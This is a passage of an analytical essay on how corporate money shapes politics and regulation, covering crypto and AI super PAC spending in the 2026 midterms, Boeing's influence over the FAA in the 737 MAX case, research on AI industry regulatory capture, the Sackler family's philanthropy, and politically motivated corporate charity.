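Judging crypto's year by dollars can also mislead, because a single race accounts for about a quarter of the total. Brown ran again in Ohio, in a special election for the Senate seat that JD Vance had left. Crypto super PACs spent more than $40 million supporting the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, and $24 million attacking Brown. That was more than four times what the industry spent on any other race, and Brown won.

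The two Ohio races are still worth comparing because Brown was the target and the industry the main attacker in both. The industry spent $40 million in 2024, when Brown lost, and $64 million in 2026, when he won. The obvious difference is the national mood, which favored Republicans in 2024 and Democrats in 2026. The results don't show how many votes the ads moved, but they suggest that even a very large sum matters less than which party the national mood favors.

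In 2026 the crypto industry mostly backed the losing party. Its super PACs spent $125.5 million helping Republicans and $45 million helping Democrats, and most of the Democratic money went to primaries or to safe incumbents. Bryan Steil of Wisconsin, an important ally who chairs the House subcommittee on digital assets, lost his seat despite $1.9 million in help. The super PACs also spent about $10 million opposing Juliana Stratton in the Illinois Senate primary and failed to stop her. In Nebraska, Fairshake spent $13.5 million against an independent challenger to Senator Pete Ricketts, who sits on the Banking Committee, and Ricketts kept his seat.

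Crypto did better in the primaries. Of the $48.5 million that its super PACs spent in competitive primaries and runoffs, $30.8 million went to winners, among them Andy Barr of Kentucky, who is now going to the Senate. The industry therefore has some new allies in Congress, but it also has new opponents. Democrats will take control of both chambers in January, and crypto lobbyists trying to repair relations have met a "wall of resentment," in Politico's words, quoted in Political Wire's *Crypto Faces a Blue Wave Reckoning* (2026). The spending may have reduced those lobbyists' access.

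The AI networks mostly avoided this kind of risk in the autumn. A few days before the election, Sledge calculated that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Campaign finance observers attributed the low share to the public's growing dislike of AI and data centers. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The most it spent on a close race was $4.8 million, for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline" during the campaign.

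Public First called the results a crushing blow to the AI industry's campaign against regulation. That conclusion suited Public First, which had also backed losing Republicans. It did succeed in Colorado, where Manny Rutinel unseated a Republican it had spent $600,000 opposing. Before the vote, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election.

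The AI networks' spending on safe seats can be read more generously. Sledge suggested in The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) that the companies may only want a few friends in Congress, since a handful of members can be enough to stop a bill. If so, the spending should be judged by what those members do in committee over the next two years, which is not yet known, rather than by wins and losses in close races.

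### Quieter channels

Elections drew attention to AI companies in 2026, and that attention hurt them. The companies also used channels that voters hardly notice, including ordinary lobbying. Tanglis and O'Grady (2026), in *Generative Influence*, found that 3,570 people lobbied the federal government on AI issues in 2025, up from 1,332 in 2022. The 2025 figure is 26 percent of all federal lobbyists, although most also worked on other issues.

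Companies also gave money to groups that help elect the officials who enforce the law against them. State attorneys general can sue AI developers, and each party has a national association that raises money to elect its own candidates to the office. According to *AI Companies Are Funding the AGs Investigating Them* (Moore, 2026), technology companies that develop AI gave the two associations more than $2 million between the start of 2025 and July 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, Google gave $250,000, Meta $200,000 and Amazon $125,000 to each association. Giving the same amount to both sides looks more like an attempt to stay on good terms with whoever wins than a preference for one party's policies.

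| Company | To the Democratic association | To the Republican association |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $75,000 (April 2025), $125,000 (March 2026) | $75,000 (May 2025) |
| Anthropic | none recorded | $250,000 (May 2026) |
| xAI | $25,000 (May 2026) | none recorded |

The strangest gift came from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which gave $25,000 to an association of which California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is a prominent member. At the time, xAI was suing Bonta to block a law on disclosing training data, and he was investigating the company over sexual deepfakes made with its model Grok. A federal judge had refused to suspend the law in March, two months before the gift.

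This spending did not make the companies immune from legal action. In June 2026 a group of attorneys general led by Letitia James of New York, a Democrat, subpoenaed OpenAI, and Florida's Republican attorney general sued it. OpenAI had donated to both parties' associations. The donations might have softened cases that never became public, or won a friendlier hearing before a case began, but the public evidence shows only that companies donated and that officials investigated or sued them anyway.

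Other money went to travel for senior congressional aides. The Innovative Future Collective, a nonprofit founded in December 2024, has taken them to San Francisco, New York, Los Angeles and London to visit companies such as Meta, Amazon and Palantir. Of the 15 members of its advisory committee, 12 are current or recent corporate lobbyists (Moore, 2026, *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips*). Its founders are Democratic fundraisers who also work for Senate campaigns. Google and Amazon help fund the group (Shaw, 2026, *Democrats' Fundraisers Are Also Running AI's Congressional Access Operation*). The group calls the trips educational and says that it "does not engage in advocacy."

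*Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reports that another industry nonprofit flew a dozen aides to Austin while Congress was preparing AI legislation. The aides, including some who worked for the co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI task force, met executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia and other companies. Such trips give companies hours or days with the people who draft the bills, which is access that CREDO's volunteers could not have expected. A company also needs something to show its visitors, such as a laboratory, which a thief would not have even if he could pay for the hotel.

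The last channel concerns whom super PACs pay, which they must disclose to the FEC. Campaign Legal Center's complaint, filed on May 5, 2026, says that Think Big had paid 96.8 percent of its spending to Lantern Production Consultants, and American Mission had paid 94.4 percent of its spending to Summit Ridge Media Group. Both firms were formed in Delaware on October 30, 2025. Both list Nevada mail centers as their addresses, neither has a website, and neither appears to have clients outside the Leading the Future network. Yet they supposedly handled television and digital advertising, text messages, consulting and even banking fees.

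Campaign Legal Center alleges that the two firms are shells that pass the money on to the real vendors, and that the super PACs broke the law by not naming those vendors. Birnbaum (2026) reports in *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* that the super PACs deny wrongdoing and that Public First has also drawn criticism for disclosing little about its donors. The FEC already had too few commissioners to act on any complaint when this one was filed, and it still does.

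A thief has to explain where money came from, so hiding vendors would not in itself help. A dark money nonprofit would help more, because it keeps its donors' names private. The Leading the Future network includes one, Build American AI, which promotes the AI industry.

### State laws and stalled federal bills

Leading the Future's main aim is a federal law that overrides state AI laws, and as of December 2026 there is no such law. California's SB 53, in force since January, requires large developers of frontier AI models to document a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Bores will not be in Congress, but his RAISE Act takes effect in New York on January 1, 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul weakened it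 considerably before it became final. Moore cites a count of around 109 AI laws that states enacted in 2026, on top of about 100 measures in 2025.

The industry's allies have tried several times to override state AI laws. Senator Ted Cruz tried and failed in Congress in 2025. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling his administration to sue states that regulate AI and withhold funds from them, according to Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026). The order was the most the industry got, and election spending can't explain much of it, because American Mission bought its first ads that same month. An executive order can't repeal a state law. Only the state, the courts or Congress can undo one. The White House published a framework for national legislation in March 2026, but a week later there was still no agreed way to get it through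 Congress, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026).

Supporters of stricter rules have not won in Congress either. It has passed none of the three major proposals, which are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

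A few allies in safe seats might be enough to keep Congress from regulating AI, at a modest cost to AI companies. But Congress had not regulated AI before the super PACs existed, so its inaction is poor evidence that they achieved anything. Overriding state regulation of AI is much harder because it takes a majority in the House and usually 60 votes in the Senate. From January, the companies will have to find those votes in a Congress run by Democrats.

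## Regulation: Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration

Congress leaves most technical rules to agencies, and a company that works with an agency every day can influence it without winning an election or a vote. One of the best-documented examples is Boeing's relationship with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve the design of a new airliner before US airlines can fly it. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, congressional investigators and prosecutors obtained internal emails and test records that outsiders almost never see.

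### Capture theory and a stricter test

Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, listed four things that an industry may want from the state: cash subsidies, limits on new competitors, help against substitute products, and fixed prices. As an example of limits on competitors, he noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then controlled US air routes, had not let any new major airline start up since the board's creation in 1938.

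Stigler argued that industries usually prefer such limits to cash, because a subsidy attracts new firms that want a share of it. By his figures, quotas on imported oil cost Americans at least $5 billion a year, although $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the refiners.

The $5 billion came to $25 for each of about 200 million Americans. Hardly anyone would study oil policy to save $25 a year, let alone organize a campaign, but a refiner could have millions of dollars at stake. ProMarket (2021) traces this part of the theory to the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that small groups can act together more easily. Someone in a very large group can leave the work to others and still enjoy the result, so often nobody does it. Voters can't easily correct this in elections, because they elect representatives to decide hundreds of issues rather than voting on oil quotas alone.

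This became known as capture theory, although Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture," as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. The theory is probably too sweeping. Stigler wrote that industries acquire regulation "as a rule," which a later ProMarket essay calls an overclaim. He accepted that some rules, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, hurt the industries they cover, but he treated them as exceptions.

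Carpenter and Moss (2013), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a stricter standard: anyone who alleges capture has to show what the public interest required, that regulation moved "consistently or repeatedly" away from it and towards the industry, and that the industry intended this. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes their definition in full. A bad decision does not count as capture if the agency was simply short of staff, and a rule that an industry likes does not count if the public also gains from it. Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree, so an industry may have captured an agency on one question and not on another.

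### Why Boeing's staff certified Boeing's aircraft

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, and federal law has long let it delegate the work to private individuals, including manufacturers' employees. In March 2019 its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told a Senate committee that doing everything in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Expertise was also a problem, because the engineers who best understood a new Boeing system usually worked for Boeing.

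The FAA used to appoint these delegates one by one, and they dealt directly with its own engineers. Under a rule it adopted in 2005, it could instead authorize a whole company, whose managers then chose and supervised the delegates. Boeing received this authority in 2009. About 1,500 of its employees came to do certification work on the FAA's behalf, and the FAA office that oversaw them had fewer than 50 people. The delegates were supposed to apply the FAA's rules, but Boeing paid them and decided their promotions. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39 percent of the delegates who responded saw signs of undue pressure.

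The FAA also delegated more to Boeing as the 737 MAX project went on. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that by November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to the company. These plans set out how a manufacturer will show that each system meets the rules.

Congress widened the delegation in a law that President Trump signed on October 5, 2018. The law required the FAA to delegate fully every function listed in a company's approved procedures manual. The agency could take a function back only if a later inspection or investigation showed that safety and the public interest required it. Before the law, FAA managers could keep control of whatever worried them. The New York Times reported in 2019 that Boeing had lobbied for the change and that a union representing FAA staff had raised concerns about it.

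### What Boeing left out

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and sat further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some steep maneuvers. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail.

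MCAS originally worked only at high speed and needed two kinds of sensor reading to act. In March 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. The new version could act on data from a single sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could repeatedly push the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

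Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move pilots from the older 737 to the MAX without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the FAA required any. In March 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The FAA officials who decided on training believed that MCAS activated only in rare high-speed conditions. In November, Forkner saw it activate at low speed in a simulator and told a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)," but he did not correct what he had told the FAA.

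In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged that the result would be catastrophic. FAA guidance let manufacturers assume that pilots would react in about four seconds. Investigators for the House Transportation Committee found that at least four of Boeing's delegates had known about the test, and found no evidence that anyone had told the FAA.

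Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, killing 189 people. The FAA then estimated that without a software fix, the 737 MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, killing 157 people and bringing the combined death toll to 346. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading had set off MCAS. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash, later than most other countries' regulators.

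### The House report and the criminal case

In September 2020, the House committee released its final report, written by the Democratic majority's staff. The report blamed Boeing's engineers for faulty assumptions, Boeing's managers for concealing information, and the FAA for "grossly insufficient oversight." It also documented two cases in which FAA managers overruled their own technical experts after Boeing objected. One concerned the 737 MAX's rudder cables, which the experts thought an exploding engine could cut. The other concerned lightning protection on the 787, another Boeing airliner.

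In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and agreed to pay $2.5 billion. Most of this went to airlines, $500 million to the victims' families, and $243.6 million was a criminal fine. In return, prosecutors promised to drop the charge after three years if Boeing kept to the agreement. A jury acquitted Forkner of fraud in 2022, after his lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had withheld information from him too.

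Two days before the three years were up, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to prevent and detect fraud, and in July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty. A federal judge, Reed O'Connor, rejected the plea deal that December, partly because of how an independent monitor would be chosen. In May 2025 the department, now under the Trump administration, agreed to stop seeking a conviction in exchange for about $1.1 billion in payments and safety spending. O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025, although he wrote that he did not think dismissal served the public interest. Some of the families asked an appeals court to revive the case.

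### Capture, underfunding or deception?

The 2018 law comes closest to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard. The public had an interest in letting the FAA keep whatever work it judged risky, and Boeing lobbied for the law, which made that harder. Delegating routine work may free FAA engineers for the dangerous parts, but the law also covered work that the FAA might not have considered routine. The law can't have caused the flaws in the 737 MAX, because the FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017.

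The two decisions to overrule the experts also look like capture, since FAA managers moved towards Boeing's position after Boeing pressed them. The evidence is a little weaker here, because a manager can honestly decide that a safety feature isn't worth its cost.

Underfunding explains much of the FAA's delegation before 2018. Congress would not pay for thousands more engineers, and the FAA had been delegating for decades before the 737 MAX. Industry influence also played some part, since manufacturers favored the 2005 rule that gave them more control over the delegates.

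Boeing deceived the FAA by concealing MCAS, which is almost the opposite of capturing the agency. If Boeing had controlled the officials who decided on pilot training, it would have had little reason to mislead them. But delegation made the deception easier, because the people best placed to tell the FAA about the ten-second test worked for Boeing.

Boeing did not need bribes for any of this. It had technical knowledge that the FAA lacked, and it employed about 150,000 people, which gave many members of Congress a reason to listen to it. It could also offer careers to regulators. Ali Bahrami ran the FAA office that certified Boeing's airliners, left for the industry's main trade association, and returned in 2017 as the FAA's head of safety. A thief could match the roughly $15 million that Boeing spent on federal lobbying in 2018, but could not supply 1,500 engineers whom the FAA needed to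 do its work.

After Boeing admitted the deception, the FAA renewed the company's certification authority in 2022, for three years instead of the usual five, and again in 2025. No other US company could build large airliners, and the FAA still didn't have the staff to certify Boeing's on its own. If influence over a regulator depended mainly on a clean record, Boeing should have lost that authority. The renewals favor the other hypothesis about lawful money, that a lawful business's influence comes largely from what the business can do. They also suggest that such influence can survive proof of a serious crime.

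### What Congress and the FAA repaired

Congress reversed part of the delegation in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each of Boeing's delegates and assign its own staff to advise them, and manufacturers' managers face fines for interfering with delegates. Manufacturers must tell the agency about software that can move an aircraft's controls without the pilot's input. Before the FAA delegates work on a critical new system, it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

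In 2019, the FAA took over the final inspection of each new 737 MAX from Boeing. It began returning that work in September 2025, but only in alternate weeks. After the Alaska Airlines accident, it also capped MAX production at 38 aircraft a month until October 2025, which cost Boeing a lot of revenue.

So regulators can recover at least some independence, but in this case it took 346 deaths and a long investigation, and the recovery is incomplete. An expert panel requested by Congress reported in February 2024 that Boeing's managers could still retaliate against delegates, for instance through decisions on pay. Boeing also kept some of its influence in Congress. The 2020 law set a deadline after which new airliners would need a more modern cockpit warning system. In 2022, after Boeing lobbied for relief, Congress exempted two new versions of the 737 MAX in return for smaller safety improvements.

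### Evidence from AI regulation

AI companies also know far more about their products than the officials who might regulate them. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) asked policy experts from government, universities and civil society which channels of influence mattered most. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 and did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI.

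| Channel | What companies do | Interviews that raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby, hold private meetings, host events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund researchers or supply their computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold or selectively release facts about their systems | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' respect for technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
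| Media capture | Shape press coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give money, speaking invitations and similar favors | 4 |

Donations came well below agenda-setting, although the interviews predated AI companies' super PACs. Most of the experts did not think that companies had captured US AI policy. They worried mainly that rules would be too weak or absent. Only three discussed Stigler's main concern, that companies would use regulation to hold back competitors. One of the three dismissed it because AI developers were already facing "billion-dollar training runs." These are informed opinions from early in the debate, and they can't show how much any channel changed a law.

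Later research has looked at documents instead. When a US agency considers a new rule, it usually has to invite public comments, and some scholars worry that companies flood this process with technical material that nobody else can check. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 2,664 comments about 40 possible AI regulations and requests for information. At equal length, only private individuals cited fewer sources than businesses did, while universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many as businesses. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited about 1.7 times as many sources as businesses did, and drew more on law and government documents.

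Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. That seems right, but citations are a better measure of effort than of influence, because a company that can explain its position to an official in private has less need to support it with citations in public comments.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) reaches a much more alarming conclusion, calling the problem an emergency. It lists 27 mechanisms of capture and reports 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common categories were attempts to shape public debate and what the paper calls elusion of law, which includes alleged violations of privacy, copyright and labor law. Carpenter and Moss would not count most of this as capture without more evidence, because a company that breaks a rule has not necessarily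 changed it. The paper acknowledges that it does not measure how far capture has gone.

### When critics of regulation allege capture

Opponents of AI safety rules also make accusations of capture, saying that large AI companies support regulation because it will burden smaller rivals. Dickinson expects companies like Google and Facebook to shape any law specific to their technology, and would rather leave AI to general laws, such as those on fraud and injury. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists in the old story of "Bootleggers and Baptists." In that story, Baptists wanted to ban Sunday liquor sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers quietly supported the ban because it brought them customers.

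Some rules make people safer but also favor large firms. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives the economist Sam Peltzman's example of drug approval, which costs so much that established companies can afford it far more easily than small ones. Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture of this kind and criticizes several proposals for preventing it. A former congressional aide told Wei and colleagues that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, since this costs it nothing and forces its competitors to catch up.

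But a company's support for a rule does not by itself show capture. Critics also have to show that the rule serves the public worse than the alternative, and the alternative they usually prefer is no rule, which many AI companies also want. Wei and colleagues note that some companies and investors, such as Andreessen Horowitz, make accusations of capture that serve their own interests. The accusation also doesn't fit the companies' behavior well. When California considered SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have imposed safety duties on the developers of the largest models, much of the industry fought it, according to AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*. If large developers expected such rules to protect them from competition, more of them would probably have welcomed the bill.

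### Regulators that rely on developers' tests

The closest parallel to Boeing is in testing. AI developers test whether a model can, for example, help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. Most have also published frameworks setting out the precautions they will take if it can. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that companies use these tests to steer governments towards voluntary standards. The companies say that their tests are rigorous enough to support voluntary promises, but that the science of testing is too young to support binding law. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote during the debate over SB 1047 that the immaturity of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early."

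A company could honestly believe both things, since the best available test may still be too crude to write into a statute. Yew and Judge do not claim that the evaluations fail or that companies run them in bad faith, so their argument doesn't establish the intent that Carpenter and Moss require. Their argument does fit what California did after the governor vetoed SB 1047. The state passed SB 53, which requires safety frameworks that the leading developers were already publishing and lets developers decide what the frameworks contain.

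European law goes further but still depends on the developers. The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate those models themselves and to report serious incidents to regulators. The reports are meant to reveal dangers that officials would not otherwise know about, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* warns that whether they do depends entirely on what counts as a "serious incident." The FAA had a similar problem with the 2012 simulator test. It did not know the result existed, so it could not ask about it.

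AI developers in the United States do not even have to show the federal government a new model before release. Techdirt quotes an Axios report that developers will be able to submit models up to 30 days before release, under a White House framework that the administration does not plan to publish. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models itself, so it relies less on the companies' results. But it often does not publish its findings or say whether the company acted on them, so outsiders can't judge how independent the institute is.

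*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a system closer to the FAA's. Private bodies authorized and overseen by the government would certify developers that volunteered, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. Unlike Boeing's delegates, the certifiers would not be employees of the company they certify. But they would compete for customers, which would give them a reason to be lenient, as credit rating agencies had when banks paid them to rate the banks' own bonds. Ball's plan includes safeguards against this, but the government would still need engineers who can tell a lenient certifier from a careful one, and the FAA has struggled to afford such engineers.

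## Public standing: Purdue Pharma and corporate giving

Officials who can't check a company's claims themselves often listen to people who seem to have nothing to gain, such as doctors, charities and ordinary citizens. A company can pay for some of this outside support, and its owners can gain a reputation as benefactors by giving to museums and universities. The Sackler family and its drug company, Purdue Pharma, did both, and the family kept most of its good name for more than a decade after a Purdue company first pleaded guilty to a crime.

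Purdue's money falls between lawful and illicit wealth. The company was licensed and sold a drug that doctors could legally prescribe, but it marketed the drug illegally, and nobody can say which of its profits came from legitimate prescriptions.

### OxyContin and two guilty pleas

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved OxyContin, a slow-release form of the opioid painkiller oxycodone, in December 1995. The FDA let Purdue state on the label that the drug's slow absorption was believed to reduce the risk of abuse, although Purdue had run no trials to test this. Users soon found that crushing a tablet released the whole dose at once. The FDA removed the claim in 2001.

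In May 2007 the Purdue Frederick Company, an affiliate of Purdue Pharma, pleaded guilty to a felony and admitted that some of its employees had told doctors OxyContin was less addictive than other opioids. The company and three executives, who pleaded guilty to misdemeanors, agreed to pay $634.5 million. No Sackler was charged. Because the affiliate was the company convicted, Purdue Pharma could keep selling to federal health programs.

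Purdue Pharma itself pleaded guilty to three felonies in November 2020. It admitted paying doctors to prescribe more of its opioids and misleading the Drug Enforcement Administration about its efforts to keep them off the black market. The deception began in May 2007, the month of the first plea. Family members received about $10.7 billion from the company between 2008 and 2018, according to OPB's *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma set to dissolve* (2026), though they said nearly half of it went to the business's taxes.

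### Gifts, pain groups and former officials

The Sacklers were famous donors long before OxyContin. The brothers Arthur, Mortimer and Raymond paid for a wing of the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York that opened in 1978. Arthur died in 1987, and his heirs sold his share of Purdue before it made OxyContin, but the other two branches kept giving. The Louvre named a wing after the family in 1997, and Oxford University named a library after them in 2001. The family first built its reputation with money from older businesses, and a museum that already had a Sackler wing had little reason to scrutinize later gifts.

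Other gifts were more directly related to Purdue's painkillers. Tufts University in Massachusetts started a master's program in pain research and policy with Purdue's money, and a Purdue executive lectured there. In 2019, an outside review commissioned by Tufts found that the money had not materially skewed research. It also found that the medical school had decided against a book on the opioid crisis as shared reading for new students, partly out of concern for its relationship with the Sackler family.

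Purdue also funded pain societies and patient groups. In 1997 two professional societies, both with funding from opioid makers, endorsed opioids for long-term pain and described the risk of addiction as low. The doctor who chaired their committee later became a Purdue executive. In 2018 the Democratic staff of a Senate committee reported that five opioid makers had paid nearly $9 million to 14 such groups between 2012 and 2017, with Purdue paying the most, over $4 million. Several of the groups objected when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention proposed a guideline advising doctors to prescribe opioids more cautiously, but the agency issued it in 2016.

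Purdue also hired former public officials. The FDA examiner who oversaw the medical review of OxyContin was working for Purdue within about three years of approving the drug. Jay McCloskey, who was one of the first officials to warn doctors about OxyContin when he was the chief federal prosecutor in Maine, later became a Purdue consultant. Rudy Giuliani, the former mayor of New York, began working for the company in 2002 and took part in the talks that led to the 2007 plea. The prosecutors on that case had wanted to charge the three executives with felonies, but their superiors in the Justice Department would not approve the charges, and nobody has shown that Giuliani caused that decision.

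It is unclear what this public standing achieved, and there is no good evidence that museum gifts led to looser drug rules. The pain groups probably mattered more, because doctors and officials took them for independent experts, but they lost their clearest fight with a regulator. A thief could also have paid for a museum wing, but a thief with no painkiller to sell would have gained little from funding a pain society.

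### How long the name lasted

| Date | Event | Time since the first plea |
|---|---|---|
| September 2013 | Serpentine Sackler Gallery opens in London | 6 years |
| Summer 2017 | Victoria and Albert Museum opens its Sackler Courtyard | 10 years |
| March 2019 | Tate and the Guggenheim stop accepting Sackler gifts | nearly 12 years |
| July 2019 | Louvre removes the name | 12 years |
| December 2019 | Tufts removes the name | 12½ years |
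| December 2021 | Metropolitan Museum removes the name from seven spaces | 14½ years |
| October 2022 | Victoria and Albert Museum removes the name | 15½ years |

The first plea was national news, but museums did not react to it for ten years. Few museum visitors connected Purdue or OxyContin with the Sacklers. Two long magazine articles made the connection in October 2017. A few months later the photographer Nan Goldin, who had been addicted to OxyContin, started leading protests inside museums, and in June 2018 Massachusetts sued members of the family by name. Goldin also told the National Portrait Gallery in London that she would not show her work there if it took a £1 million Sackler gift. In March 2019 the gallery and the family agreed to drop the gift.

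The appearance hypothesis needs some adjusting to fit Purdue. Allen Stanford, the Ponzi schemer, made his political gifts publicly while his fraud was hidden. In Purdue's case, the gifts and the crime were both public, and the donor's standing survived until somebody made the gifts embarrassing to keep. The Louvre and Tufts acted before the second guilty plea, so they weren't responding to a new conviction.

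The family has since lost much of the money too. Purdue filed for bankruptcy in September 2019. In June 2024, the Supreme Court rejected its first settlement, which would have shielded the Sacklers even from victims who had not agreed to it. Under the new plan, creditors can choose whether to give up their claims against the family, according to Bloomberg Government's *Purdue Pharma Gets Court Nod for Bankruptcy Exit, Sackler Deal*. The plan took effect on May 1, 2026, and delivers about $7.4 billion, including $6.5 billion to $7 billion from the family, according to Davis Polk's *Purdue Pharma completes chapter 11 restructuring*, an account by the company's lawyers. The family's share is more than it says it kept, after tax, from the decade following the first plea, although it has had years to invest the money and will pay in installments.

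Purdue no longer exists. The states appointed the board of its successor, Knoa Pharma. Colliander (2026) reported in *Sacklers lyxvilla ska säljas* that in October 2026 a judge refused to stop the sale of a Connecticut mansion belonging to Richard Sackler, who once ran Purdue, and did not rule out evicting him.

The settlement also bars the company from lobbying or marketing opioids, according to HMP Global Learning Network. It bars family members from having institutions named after them in return for gifts.

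### Corporate charity as political influence

The Sacklers' gifts were unusually large and visible. Most corporate charity gets little attention, and some of it seems to follow political interest. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) uses tax returns to track where foundations linked to the largest US companies gave. It also matches the issues in each company's lobbying reports to the members of Congress whose committees handle them. If giving is partly political, a company's foundation should give more in a member's district when that member joins a committee the company lobbies.

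The foundations did give more, by a small but consistent amount. When a member left Congress, giving to the district fell and later recovered. Donations from the companies' political action committees (PACs) followed the same pattern. A charity was more than four times as likely to get a grant if a politician sat on its board, even after allowing for its size, state and field. In one of the paper's examples, the Walmart Foundation gave $6,000 in 2010 to a charity named after Representative Joe Baca. He sat on the Financial Services Committee, and Walmart was then lobbying over credit card fees.

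Bertrand and colleagues estimated how much corporate charity was political by assuming that all PAC money is political. A 1 percent increase in the number of a company's issues that a member's committees covered was associated with a 0.637 percent increase in PAC money and a 0.040 percent increase in charity. The charitable response was 6.3 percent as strong, so they treated 6.3 percent of corporate charity as political. That share of all $18 billion in US corporate giving in 2014 is about $1.13 billion, or 2.5 times what PACs gave candidates and 35 percent of what companies and others spent on federal lobbying.

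The dollar figure is rough, because other versions of the calculation put the politically motivated share as high as 15.9 percent, and the $18 billion includes giving by companies outside the sample. On the main estimate, over 90 percent of corporate charity has no political motive of this kind. The study also can't show what companies got in return. Still, this kind of influence has advantages for a company. The gift is tax-deductible, and no public record links it to the legislator.

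A second study, *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021), examined whether companies get support on federal rules from the charities they fund. Federal agencies must consider public comments on their proposed rules, and they may trust a charity more than a business. The study matched foundation grants to comments that companies and charities filed between 2003 and 2016. In the year after a grant, a charity was 76 percent more likely to comment on the same rule as its donor. Its comments were also closer in wording to the donor's than they were at other times. Grants made after the comment period showed no such link, which makes it less likely that the company and the charity simply shared an interest.

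Bertrand and colleagues give two explanations. Some charities may change what they write in exchange for money. Or companies may find charities that already agree with them and pay for the staff time to write. Even the second can mislead an agency that doesn't know about the grant, because the agency hears from the charities a company chose to fund and not from those it passed over. The paper quotes a Monsanto executive on the importance of "keeping Monsanto in the background" while grantees defended its weedkiller.

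Agencies seemed to pay more attention to companies with this kind of support. When a recent grantee had also commented, the agency's discussion of the final rule more closely resembled the company's comment and cited the company 33 percent more often. The 33 percent figure covers only agencies that usually name commenters, and the effect mostly disappears when other agencies are included. Citations may not mean much anyway, since Tran and colleagues describe research on 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text.

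A charity has little reason to ask how a donor made its money, so a thief with a foundation could make the same grants. Sam Bankman-Fried of FTX built a reputation as a philanthropist in much the same way. But only someone with the right kind of business would gain from the grants, as with the 2004 tax holiday.

### Fake comments on net neutrality

A company without enough real supporters can pay someone to fabricate them. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging them for faster delivery. The FCC received more than 22 million comments, and the New York attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake (Arbel, 2021).

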